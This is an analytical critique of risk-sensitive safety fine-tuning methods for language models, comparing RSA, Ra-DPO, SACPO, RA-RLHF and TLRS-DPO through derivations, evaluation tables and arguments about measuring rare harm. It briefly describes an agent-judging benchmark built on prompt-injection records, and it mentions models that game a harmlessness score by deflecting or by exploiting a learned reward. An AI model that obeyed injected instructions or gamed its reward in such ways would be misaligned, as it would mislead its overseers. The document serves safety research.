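$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\big(u-\alpha\beta\,[S(y_l)-\mathrm{sg}(S(y_w))]\big),\qquad S(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Phi_{z\sim\pi_r}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_r(z\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(z\mid s_t)}\Big],$$

where $u$ is DPO's margin, now measured against $\pi_r$. The form is that of Ra-DPO₂, and the helpfulness-trained model has replaced the original reference model everywhere, including inside the sequential risk ratio $S$.

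For costs, the published risk term turns out to be right. With the corrected sign, a token's cost is $-\beta'\log(\pi^*/\pi_r)$ plus a constant. Write $X(z)$ for $\log(\pi^*/\pi_r)$. The safety credit for a token is minus its cost advantage, which works out to

$$-A^c(s_t,z)=\beta'X(z)+\Phi_{z'\sim\pi_r}\big[-\beta'X(z')\big].$$

The minus sign is inside $\Phi$ from the start. If $\Phi$ is the average of the upper tail, $\beta'$ moves outside $\Phi$ and the formula becomes the log ratio plus the sequential risk ratio. This derivation is valid because it starts from a cost and an upper-tail measure, whereas Ra-DPO's derivation reached the same expression only through an invalid step.

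The change of anchor matters more for safety than any of the algebra. With the upper tail, the sequential risk ratio is largest when training removes a token that the anchor model would occasionally write. The anchor is now a model trained only to be helpful, which will sometimes begin its reply to a dangerous request by complying. The second step is meant to remove such openings, but the risk term penalizes their removal. The loss applies this penalty directly to the dispreferred responses, which in this step are the more harmful ones. A larger $\alpha$ or a smaller tail strengthens the penalty, which serves the first of RSA's stated aims, limiting drift, but works against the second.

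The risk measure can make a policy more cautious in one way. When the policy fits the safety labels exactly, an upper-tail $\Phi$ makes it avoid prefixes after which the anchor model might do harm. As in Ra-DPO, this effect is indirect because it comes through the fit to the labels. Which effect dominates in a real model is an empirical question.

### Averaging two models

Finding the right $\lambda$ normally takes repeated training and evaluation, and evaluations of text are noisy. Wachi and colleagues avoid the search by training the second step once with a deliberately large multiplier, which gives an overcautious model. They then average its weights with those of the helpfulness-trained model:

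$$\theta=q\,\theta_{\text{safe}}+(1-q)\,\theta_{r}.$$

Raising $q$ moves the result toward the cautious model without further training. In the paper's comparisons with Alpaca-7B, $q=0.25$ won 79.8% on helpfulness and 54.5% on harmlessness, while $q=0.75$ won 76.4% and 76.8%. The higher setting therefore gained much more in harmlessness than it lost in helpfulness.

RSA(P) is the same procedure with RSA's losses. Zhang and colleagues write the formula with the weights swapped, so that $q$ multiplies the helpfulness-trained model. Their results contradict this. At $q=0.99$, RSA(P) has a harmlessness rating of 1443, while their helpfulness-trained model has 983. If that model had 99% of the weight, RSA(P) would be unlikely to be so much safer.

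Neither version of the theory covers the averaged model. The risk term affected one parent model's probabilities during training, and averaging two networks' parameters does not average their probabilities in any simple way, so no bound on drift or tail cost carries over.

### The tests of generated text

The dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, contains about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs. Each pair has two labels, one for the more helpful response and one for the less harmful. Every method starts from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B. Zhang and colleagues trained DPO, Ra-DPO, SACPO and RSA themselves, using a form of fine-tuning that updates only a small set of added parameters. They downloaded the three Beaver models.

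They tested helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts from AlpacaEval and harmlessness on the 83 provocative, or "red-teaming," prompts from the Safe RLHF study. Wachi and colleagues had introduced this split after noticing that a judge who sees only dangerous prompts tends to rate safe models as helpful too. The Elo ratings again summarize DeepSeek-R1's verdicts, with Alpaca-7B at 1000. For the methods other than SACPO and RSA, they are:

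| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness only | 1214 | 981 |
| Ra-DPO, helpfulness only | 1257 | 983 |
| Beaver v1 | 1103 | 1158 |
| Beaver v2 | 899 | 1236 |
| Beaver v3 | 1047 | 1243 |

SACPO and RSA differ only in the risk terms, so they make the informative comparison:

| Setting | Helpfulness: SACPO | Helpfulness: RSA | Harmlessness: SACPO | Harmlessness: RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
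| Two steps, 0.1 | 1070 | 1154 | 1115 | 1123 |
| Two steps, 0.05 | 1141 | 1247 | 1301 | 1315 |
| Two steps, 0.025 | 1243 | 1182 | 1394 | 1330 |
| Two steps, 0.01 | 1267 | 1182 | 1389 | 1404 |
| Averaged, $q=0.25$ | 1194 | 1251 | 1059 | 1148 |
| Averaged, $q=0.5$ | 1170 | 1303 | 1132 | 1266 |
| Averaged, $q=0.75$ | 1120 | 1323 | 1193 | 1317 |
| Averaged, $q=0.90$ | 1177 | 1321 | 1430 | 1437 |
| Averaged, $q=0.95$ | 1190 | 1318 | 1471 | 1391 |
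| Averaged, $q=0.99$ | 1128 | 1306 | 1179 | 1443 |

For the two-step models, there is no consistent difference. RSA's harmlessness is higher by 8, 14 and 15 points at three settings and lower by 64 at the fourth. Its helpfulness is higher at the two weaker safety settings and lower at the two stronger ones. A head-to-head match between equal models on 83 prompts has a standard error of roughly 40 Elo points, so gaps of 8 to 15 points are within the noise.

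RSA's advantage is in the averaged models, where it is more helpful at all six settings and less harmful at five. But the baseline, SACPO, sometimes failed to stop after answering, which made its responses much longer at four of the settings. On the red-teaming prompts, averaged SACPO's mean response length was 908, 1212, 1271 and 1512 at those settings, against 406 at $q=0.90$ and 408 at $q=0.95$ (the paper gives no unit). In the paper's samples, the SACPO model adds dozens of repeated hashtags after one answer and repeats an unrelated grammar exercise after another.

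This seems to come from a fault in the merging or in the parent model, and is unlikely to be a property of SACPO itself. A model that is 99% its cautious parent should behave almost exactly like that parent. The two-step SACPO model at 0.01, the setting Wachi and colleagues used for the parent, had a mean length of 427 and a harmlessness rating of 1389, but the averaged model at $q=0.99$ had a mean length of 1512 and a harmlessness rating of 1179. Wachi and colleagues' own averaged model at $q=0.75$ also beat Alpaca-7B on helpfulness far more often than Beaver v1 did, 76% against 60%, whereas the corresponding pair in the RSA tests is nearly tied, 17 Elo points apart.

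That leaves $q=0.90$ and $q=0.95$ for a fair comparison. RSA leads on helpfulness by 144 points at $q=0.90$ and 128 at $q=0.95$, which corresponds to winning about two thirds of comparisons. On harmlessness, it leads by 7 points at $q=0.90$ and trails by 80 at $q=0.95$. Averaged SACPO, which has no risk measure, has the highest harmlessness rating of all 26 models, 1471.

So RSA's remaining gain over SACPO is in helpfulness. Part of that gain is unrelated to the harm measure, because RSA's first step is Ra-DPO, which was already 43 points more helpful than DPO in these tests.

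### Tail risk without a tail statistic

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that RSA "significantly suppresses tail risks." Elo ratings cannot support this, since they summarize which of two responses a judge preferred on average. The other evidence consists of average harmlessness scores in eight categories of prompt, box plots of the scores in each category, and two-dimensional maps of the responses in which RSA's answers to harmful and harmless prompts are well separated.

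The box plots come closest to measuring tail risk. RSA(P) has high scores with less spread than Alpaca-7B, Beaver v3 or SACPO(P). But 83 prompts in eight categories is about ten per category, so the bottom of each box plot depends on one or two responses. The plots also show the spread across different prompts, whereas tail risk in the paper's theory concerns the responses a model might give to the same prompt. Measuring that requires many samples per prompt, and Zhang and colleagues do not state how many they drew. If they drew only one, a model that writes a harmful response once in a thousand tries would have a 92% chance of producing none in the test, and a model with a harm rate of 3.5% would still have a 5% chance.

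Methods for measuring the tail exist. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that people score a set of responses to each prompt and average the worst scores to directly estimate whole-response CVaR. For harm too rare to find this way, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) samples responses from deliberately unsafe versions of a model and reweights them to estimate how often the original model would have written them.

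Harmlessness ratings are also a poor measure of the average harm rate. Zhang and colleagues say they follow the protocol of Wachi and colleagues, whose judging instructions favor extra helpful information once a response is safe, so two refusals can get different scores. Averaged RSA at $q=0.99$ rates 200 points above Beaver v3, equivalent to winning 76% of comparisons. If Beaver v3's harm rate on these prompts is close to the 2.45% in the Safe RLHF study, most of those wins must be over responses that were already harmless.

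Zhang and colleagues trained RSA at five CVaR levels from 0.90 to 0.99 and five entropic settings from 1 to 5, but they show only the two-dimensional maps for these models. Reporting the harm rate at each level would have directly tested the claim that the risk measure suppresses rare harm, because if it does, harm should fall as the measure becomes more risk-averse. They also do not report which measure and level the RSA models in the Elo ratings used.

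### Judging records of agents

The last experiment uses *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024), a set of 569 records of AI agents using tools such as email or smart-home controls. The tested model reads each record and decides whether the agent's actions were safe. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a test of whether a model stays safe over long conversations, but the records average 2.6 turns and the tested model takes no part in the conversation. A model could judge the records well and still write harmful answers, or the reverse.

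The RSA results cover only the 414 records that involve injection attacks, in which someone hides malicious instructions in the text that an agent reads. Of these, 200 are unsafe and 214 are safe. The starting model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model flags, specificity is the share of safe records that it clears, and F1 combines recall with the share of flagged records that are unsafe.

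| Model | Recall (%) | Specificity (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.0 | 39.7 | 56.0 |
| Ra-DPO, entropic | 71.5 | 34.1 | 59.0 |
| Ra-DPO, CVaR | 72.5 | 36.5 | 60.3 |
| SACPO | 83.0 | 22.9 | 62.5 |
| RSA, entropic | 91.0 | 30.8 | 68.7 |
| RSA, CVaR | 81.0 | 49.1 | 68.8 |
| Calling every record unsafe | 100 | 0 | 65.1 |

The last row is calculated for a rule that flags every record as unsafe, as a baseline for the F1 scores. SACPO improves on the starting model by calling more records unsafe, whether they are or not, and it still scores below this rule. RSA with CVaR scores above it. RSA with CVaR correctly flags nearly as many unsafe records as SACPO and correctly identifies twice as many safe ones, which is its clearest advantage over SACPO in the paper.

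The size of the improvement depends on an oddly low baseline, though. Yuan and colleagues tested the same untuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same records and found a recall of 66.5%, a specificity of 66.4% and an F1 of 65.7%, almost ten points above the starting F1 in the RSA paper. Compared with Yuan and colleagues' result, RSA with CVaR adds three points of F1, catching more unsafe records but also wrongly flagging more safe ones.

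## Per-token risk aversion and the harm rate of whole responses

Zhang and colleagues do not report harm rates for Ra-DPO or RSA, so the idea that a risk measure at each token makes harmful responses rarer rests on an argument. According to this argument, harm in a reasonably safe model begins with an unlikely token, such as an agreeable opening in reply to a dangerous request. CVaR gives such tokens extra weight, so training with it makes the model write them less often and therefore produce fewer harmful responses.

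### Where harm begins

A harmful response can be rare even though every token in it is common. If a model reaches a harmful answer only by making seven choices in a row, each with a probability of one half, it writes that answer once in 128 responses on average. A model that causes harm by choosing a single token with a probability of 0.8% has about the same harm rate, but only this second model has a rare token that a per-token tail measure could detect.

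Studies of where harm appears in a response don't settle which case is typical. In tests for *Kelp* (2025), a system that monitors responses while a model writes them, the first harmful word fell among the first ten tokens in only 1.25% of samples. But *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor, trained on 29,000 prompt–response pairs with token-level labels, that scored above 95% after reading on average the first 18% of a response. Monitors that read the whole response scored about the same.

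Both findings are compatible with harm being settled before the first harmful word. "Sure, here are the steps" contains nothing harmful, but after a dangerous request it makes harm very likely. Such an opening need not be rare, since Alpaca-7B gave harmful answers more than half the time in the Safe RLHF evaluation. Safety training seems to change mainly the probabilities of the first few tokens, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024).

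Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers an explanation for that pattern in which the token-level quantity that matters for harm is $U(s)$, the probability that the finished response is harmful given the text $s$ so far. The gradient of the harm rate at position $t$ is the covariance, over the next token $z$, between $U([s_t,z])$ and the derivative of $\log\pi_\theta(z\mid s_t)$. This covariance is zero when every possible next token leaves $U$ the same. That is true at every position after the harm is settled, so training on whole-response harm provides no gradient there.

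A token therefore affects the harm rate to the extent that it changes $U$, which its own probability doesn't determine. Most unlikely tokens are synonyms, odd punctuation or a different way to start a sentence. *EOPSA* (2026) trains a "student" model for safety using a "teacher" model's token probabilities. Among the tokens on which the two models diverged strongly, 29.0% were relevant to safety, and these accounted for 48.3% of the total KL divergence. The rest were function words and other stylistic tokens. These figures are for KL and not for a CVaR tail, but they suggest that a method that weights tokens only by how much their probability changes will put about half its weight on style.

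### Which tokens get the weight

Even if harm did begin with unlikely tokens, the sequential risk ratio would weight tokens by how much training has lowered their probability, not by how unlikely they are. A harmful opening therefore enters the tail only once training has made it less likely, and the penalty then works against that reduction, as in the earlier tenfold example.

The update rules for Ra-DPO₂ show how this plays out in training. Suppose the reference model gives the harmful opening a probability of 1%, the policy has cut it to 0.1%, and training has cut no other token at this position by as large a factor. With $\tau=5\%$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the opening fills a fifth of the tail. There are two cases, depending on what the dispreferred response contains at this position:

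| Dispreferred response contains | DPO's push on the opening's logit | Ra-DPO₂'s push |
|---|---|---|
| the harmful opening | $-0.999$ | $-0.900$ |
| some other token | $+0.001$ | $+0.101$ |

When the labeler marks the harmful opening as worse, Ra-DPO₂ still lowers its probability, but with a tenth less force than DPO. When the dispreferred response doesn't contain the harmful opening, for example because both responses are refusals, Ra-DPO₂ pushes the opening's probability back up a hundred times as hard as DPO does.

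There is a better case for drift control as a safety measure, which is that it might protect a reference model that is already safe. Suppose the reference model opens with a refusal 99% of the time, and training for helpfulness erodes this. The policy is then dropping a token that the reference model would write, which is exactly what the upper tail penalizes. But the refusal is a common token, so it dominates the ordinary average as well:

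| Chance of refusing | Forward KL | Upper-tail CVaR, 5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% falls to 95% | 0.025 | 0.041 | 1.7 |
| 99% falls to 80% | 0.181 | 0.213 | 1.2 |

If every response without the refusal is harmful, the harm rate in the last row rises from 1% to 20%. Controlling drift would help safety most in this case, but the risk measure adds least here, raising the penalty by only about a fifth, compared with a factor of 32 when a rare token's probability is cut tenfold.

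It also treats drift as bad on every prompt, which is wrong for safety training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for training reasoning models to be safe, reports that the divergence between the trained and original models at each token position stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts and was very low on general prompts. That looks right, because the model changes a lot where it used to do harm and hardly at all elsewhere. A drift penalty with one weight for all prompts discourages the desirable change as much as the undesirable one.

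### What the labels contribute in RSA

In the RSA paper, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three sources of risk in training: unsafe responses that are serious but hard to detect, drift away from the reference model, and noise in human preferences. They aim to address the first two. In the loss, however, the risk measure acts only on the log ratio between the helpfulness-trained model and the policy, and so only on drift.

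The information about harm comes from the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, not from the risk term. If the two responses in every pair were swapped, the loss would train the model to be harmful, but $\Phi$, the tail fraction and the sequential risk ratio along each text would stay the same.

The labels are also poorly suited to the kind of harm that tail measures are meant for, because they record which of two responses is less harmful but not by how much. If labelers prefer a refusal to an insult 99% of the time, and to instructions for making a weapon equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives both harmful responses a cost of $\log 99\approx4.6$ above the refusal. Comparing the insult with the instructions directly would separate them, but such comparisons are rare because the two responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A risk measure applied to this inferred cost would therefore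 treat the two harms as equally severe.

### Applying the nested measure to harm itself

These objections concern the variable inside $\Phi$, so changing that variable could answer them. For example, a developer who could tell whether a response had become harmful could apply nested CVaR to an indicator of harm.

Let the cost be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if not, and let harm be irreversible within a response. Let the hazard $h_t$ be the probability that token $t$ turns a response that is still harmless into a harmful one, and assume for now that it depends only on the position. A response stays harmless if it survives every token, so the harm rate is

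$$H=1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t).$$

Now let $W_t$ be the nested risk of a harmless text just before token $t$, with $W_{T+1}=0$. The next token is harmful with probability $h_t$, and the value after it is 1. Otherwise the value is $W_{t+1}$, which is at most 1. CVaR averages the worst $\tau$ share of these outcomes, so it takes the harmful tokens first. They fill a share $g_t=\min(1,h_t/\tau)$ of the tail, and harmless tokens fill whatever is left:

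$$W_t=g_t+(1-g_t)\,W_{t+1}.$$

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives $1-W_t=(1-g_t)(1-W_{t+1})$. Applying this at every position from the end of the response to the start gives

$$W_1=1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{h_t}{\tau}\big)\Big).$$

This is the harm rate formula with each token's hazard multiplied by $1/\tau$ and capped at 1. It extends the earlier formula, which held for equal hazards no larger than $\tau$. In the earlier example of 100 tokens with a hazard of 0.1% each and a harm rate of 9.5%, setting $\tau=5\%$ raises each hazard to 2%, so the nested CVaR is $1-0.98^{100}=0.867$.

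If the hazard depends on the text so far, the same product is only a lower bound. The tail can then also include harmless tokens that lead to dangerous text, as in the earlier two-token example with the dangerous topic.

Here are some other ways to distribute the hazard over 100 tokens, all at $\tau=5\%$:

| Hazards | Harm rate | Whole-response CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% at every token | 4.9% | 0.98 | 0.63 |
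| 4.9% at one token, 0 elsewhere | 4.9% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% at every token | 9.5% | 1 | 0.87 |
| 6% at one token, 0 elsewhere | 6% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% at one token, 0 elsewhere | 50% | 1 | 1 |

The cap causes the problem in the last two rows. Cutting the hazard of the dangerous token from 50% to 6% removes most of the harm, but the nested CVaR stays at 1. Reducing the hazard of other tokens doesn't lower it either, because one factor in the product is already zero. A training method that minimized the nested CVaR would have no gradient until every hazard in the response was below 5%. On prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, a starting model like Alpaca-7B probably has a hazard far above that level at the token that determines whether it complies.

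Away from the cap there is little to gain. When all hazards are small compared with $\tau$, the factor $1-h_t/\tau$ is close to $(1-h_t)^{1/\tau}$, so

$$W_1\approx1-(1-H)^{1/\tau}.$$

For a harm rate of 9.5% and $\tau=5\%$ this gives 0.865, compared with the exact value of 0.867. The right-hand side depends only on the harm rate, so minimizing it leads to the same choice between two models as minimizing the harm rate directly. Between these extremes, nested CVaR assigns a lower risk to a hazard spread over many tokens than to the same total harm concentrated in one, as the first two rows show. It even ranks the model with a 9.5% harm rate as safer than the one with 6%. It's hard to see why a user would agree with that ranking.

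The entropic risk measure has no cap. For a yes-or-no harm with rate $H$, it equals $\frac1k\log\big(1+H(e^k-1)\big)$ whether it is applied at each token or once at the end. For positive $k$ this always rises with $H$, so using it as a training target causes no problem, but it ranks models exactly as the harm rate does.

Whole-response CVaR of a yes-or-no harm is $H/\tau$, capped at 1, so it is no improvement on the harm rate either. Tail measures become useful when harm comes in degrees. If one model is slightly rude in half its responses, with a harm score of 0.2, and another gives catastrophic advice in 1%, with a harm score of 10, both have a mean score of 0.1. The CVaR of the worst 5% is 0.2 for the first and 2 for the second. A method needs a graded score for whole responses to use this difference.

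### Training on the worst responses

Reinforcement learning methods have such a score because they train against a reward model. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) uses one in its method, RA-RLHF. The paper also describes text as a sequence of token decisions, but the reward is zero until the response ends, and the method applies the risk measure once, to the total reward.

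In each training round, the current model completes a batch of prompts and a fixed classifier scores the responses. Only the lowest-scoring fraction $\tau$, called the tail fraction, is used for an ordinary PPO update with a KL penalty. $\tau$ starts at 100% and falls gradually, because a model that trains only on its failures from the beginning may never train on good responses. For a yes-or-no harm, the same schedule would also avoid the flat region that the cap creates.

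They tested RA-RLHF by having GPT-2 write positive continuations of film reviews and non-toxic continuations of toxic text from two datasets. The next table gives classifier scores (higher is better) averaged over the worst prompts in a sample of 5,000. Both reinforcement learning methods started from a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text.

| Task | Fine-tuned base | RLHF | RA-RLHF |
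|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | $-2.47$ | $-1.16$ | $-0.44$ |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

Over three training seeds, the standard deviations on the two toxicity tasks were below 0.08, so those gains over RLHF are reliable. On film reviews the deviations were 0.37 for RLHF and 0.51 for RA-RLHF, so the gain of 0.72 is less certain. With the larger GPT-J model, the film-review score rose from $-1.51$ to $-1.11$ in a single run.

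In the theory of CVaR for one prompt, the tail is the worst responses to that prompt. In RA-RLHF, each batch mixes many prompts, so the tail is mostly responses to the most difficult ones. The evaluation also averages over difficult prompts, not over the worst of many responses to the same prompt. RA-RLHF therefore shows that a model can learn to handle difficult inputs better, but not that it gives fewer rare bad responses to ordinary inputs.

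Chaudhary and colleagues report that RA-RLHF earned a higher average reward than RLHF over all prompts, not just the difficult ones. Risk aversion can't explain that, since a policy that maximizes the average should have the higher average. Either the RLHF model had not finished learning, and concentrating on failures was a more efficient way to train, or the RA-RLHF model moved further from its reference. The second explanation gets some support from perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a fixed set of good text and which rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on film reviews. Lowering the tail fraction from 0.4 to 0.2, which makes training more risk-averse, raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

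*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* comes closer to the textbook definition. For each prompt, it samples several responses and applies CVaR to the reward of each complete response minus the penalty for diverging from the reference model. It also replaces the ranking with the threshold formula for CVaR, using a small network to predict the threshold for each prompt and tail fraction. The resulting training signal applies to every token of the response, so individual tokens don't need separate risk calculations.

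The method trains a single model for a whole range of tail fractions, which the user sets when running it. In the main experiments, the model was Pythia-70M, which is tiny, and training used tail fractions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The test then used the values in between. On a safety task based on the Safe RLHF data, the score is minus the harm that a separate cost model assigns, so higher is safer. The results below are averages over five seeds, with standard deviations of about 0.2 for the trained models:

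| Model | Worst 20% of responses | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Pythia-70M | $-2.83$ | $-2.38$ |
| RA-RLHF trained at $\tau=0.9$ | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| RA-RLHF trained at $\tau=0.5$ | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| RA-RLHF trained at $\tau=0.1$ | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Risk-conditioned model, set to the tested $\tau$ | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Here the worst responses get safer as the training objective becomes more risk-averse. Moving from $\tau=0.9$ to $\tau=0.1$ raises the score of the worst fifth by 2.9, many times the variation between seeds. The RSA tests lack such a comparison. The stronger risk aversion did not lower the broader average in this task. On film reviews, however, the model trained at $\tau=0.1$ scored 0.79 on the worst 80%, against 0.89 for the one trained at $\tau=0.9$, with large variation between seeds.

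Safety scores from 0 to 10 by a second judge, Google's language model Gemma 4, broadly agreed with the cost model. On the safety task, the untrained model won none of its comparisons with the risk-conditioned model, and RA-RLHF models trained separately for each tail fraction won between 52% and 56% of theirs. So the risk-conditioned model is slightly less safe than the separately trained models, but only one model has to be trained.

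This evidence is limited mostly by the score. A model that deflects every question could do very well on a measure of harmlessness alone, and the paper warns about models that exploit flaws in a learned reward. The paper gives no rule for choosing the tail fraction, and notes that someone could misuse the setting to make a model less careful. Like Chaudhary and colleagues, it reports average scores instead of harm rates, although counting the responses above a cost threshold would have been easy.

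Both methods also have to sample a harmful response before they can learn from it. If one in a thousand of a model's responses to a prompt is harmful, a set of 32 samples has a 3% chance of containing one. DPO has an advantage here because its training data can include harmful responses that the model would hardly ever write. A method that combined stored examples of severe harm with a graded score for whole responses would avoid both problems without a nested risk measure.

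### Risk scores for rejected tokens

TLRS-DPO keeps DPO's stored pairs. For each token in a rejected response, Ji and Wan compute $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and turn it into a non-negative risk $r_t$. They flag the tokens whose risk is at least

$$\operatorname{median}(r)+\kappa\cdot\operatorname{median}\big|r-\operatorname{median}(r)\big|,$$

where $\kappa$ sets how strict the selection is. The average risk of the flagged tokens, multiplied by a weight that grows during training, is then added to the DPO loss.

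TLRS-DPO inverts the ratio used in Ra-DPO. It penalizes tokens in rejected responses that training has made *more* likely, so if a harmful opening in a rejected response becomes ten times as common, TLRS-DPO pushes its probability back down. TLRS-DPO also considers only tokens that occur in rejected responses, whereas Ra-DPO ranks the entire vocabulary at each position.

The selection rule has a flaw in at least one of the two forms that Ji and Wan suggest. Suppose the risk is the log ratio with negative values set to zero. If training has lowered the probability of more than half of the tokens in the rejected response, as DPO is meant to, then the median and the median deviation are both zero, and every token meets the threshold, including those with no risk. The penalty becomes an average over the whole response, so a single bad token in a long text has little effect. For example, if three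 of ten tokens have log ratios of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0 and the other seven are negative, the average risk of the flagged tokens is 0.27, although the rule was supposed to single out the token at 2.0. Their smoother alternative, softplus, avoids this by keeping every risk above zero.

On safety data, Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text, judged the following shares of responses safe:

| Method | Safe responses (%) |
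|---|---|
| DPO | 76.2 |
| SePO | 80.5 |
| TIS-DPO | 82.9 |
| T-REG | 83.6 |
| TLRS-DPO | 86.8 |

The unsafe share is the closest measure to a harm rate in any of the token-level work. Averaged over three runs, it falls from 23.8% with DPO to 13.2% with TLRS-DPO. SePO, TIS-DPO and T-REG, which also treat some tokens in a response as more important than others, achieve much of this reduction. T-REG, which adds model-generated rewards for individual tokens, achieves 7.4 of the 10.6 points. The result therefore supports weighting tokens differently more than it supports this particular risk score.

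An ablation on PKU-SafeRLHF supports the same conclusion. Accuracy was 64.8% for DPO, 73.1% for the full method, and 66.5% for the method without the token scores. Ji and Wan's "risk score" fell from 0.47 to 0.31, but it measures the same kind of log ratio that the method penalizes, so the drop is not separate evidence of less harm.

A similar count for Ra-DPO and RSA would take little compute. It should compare them with TDPO and SACPO, tuned to the same drift. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5% requires about 4,700 responses from each model, or 57 for each of the 83 provocative prompts in the RSA tests.
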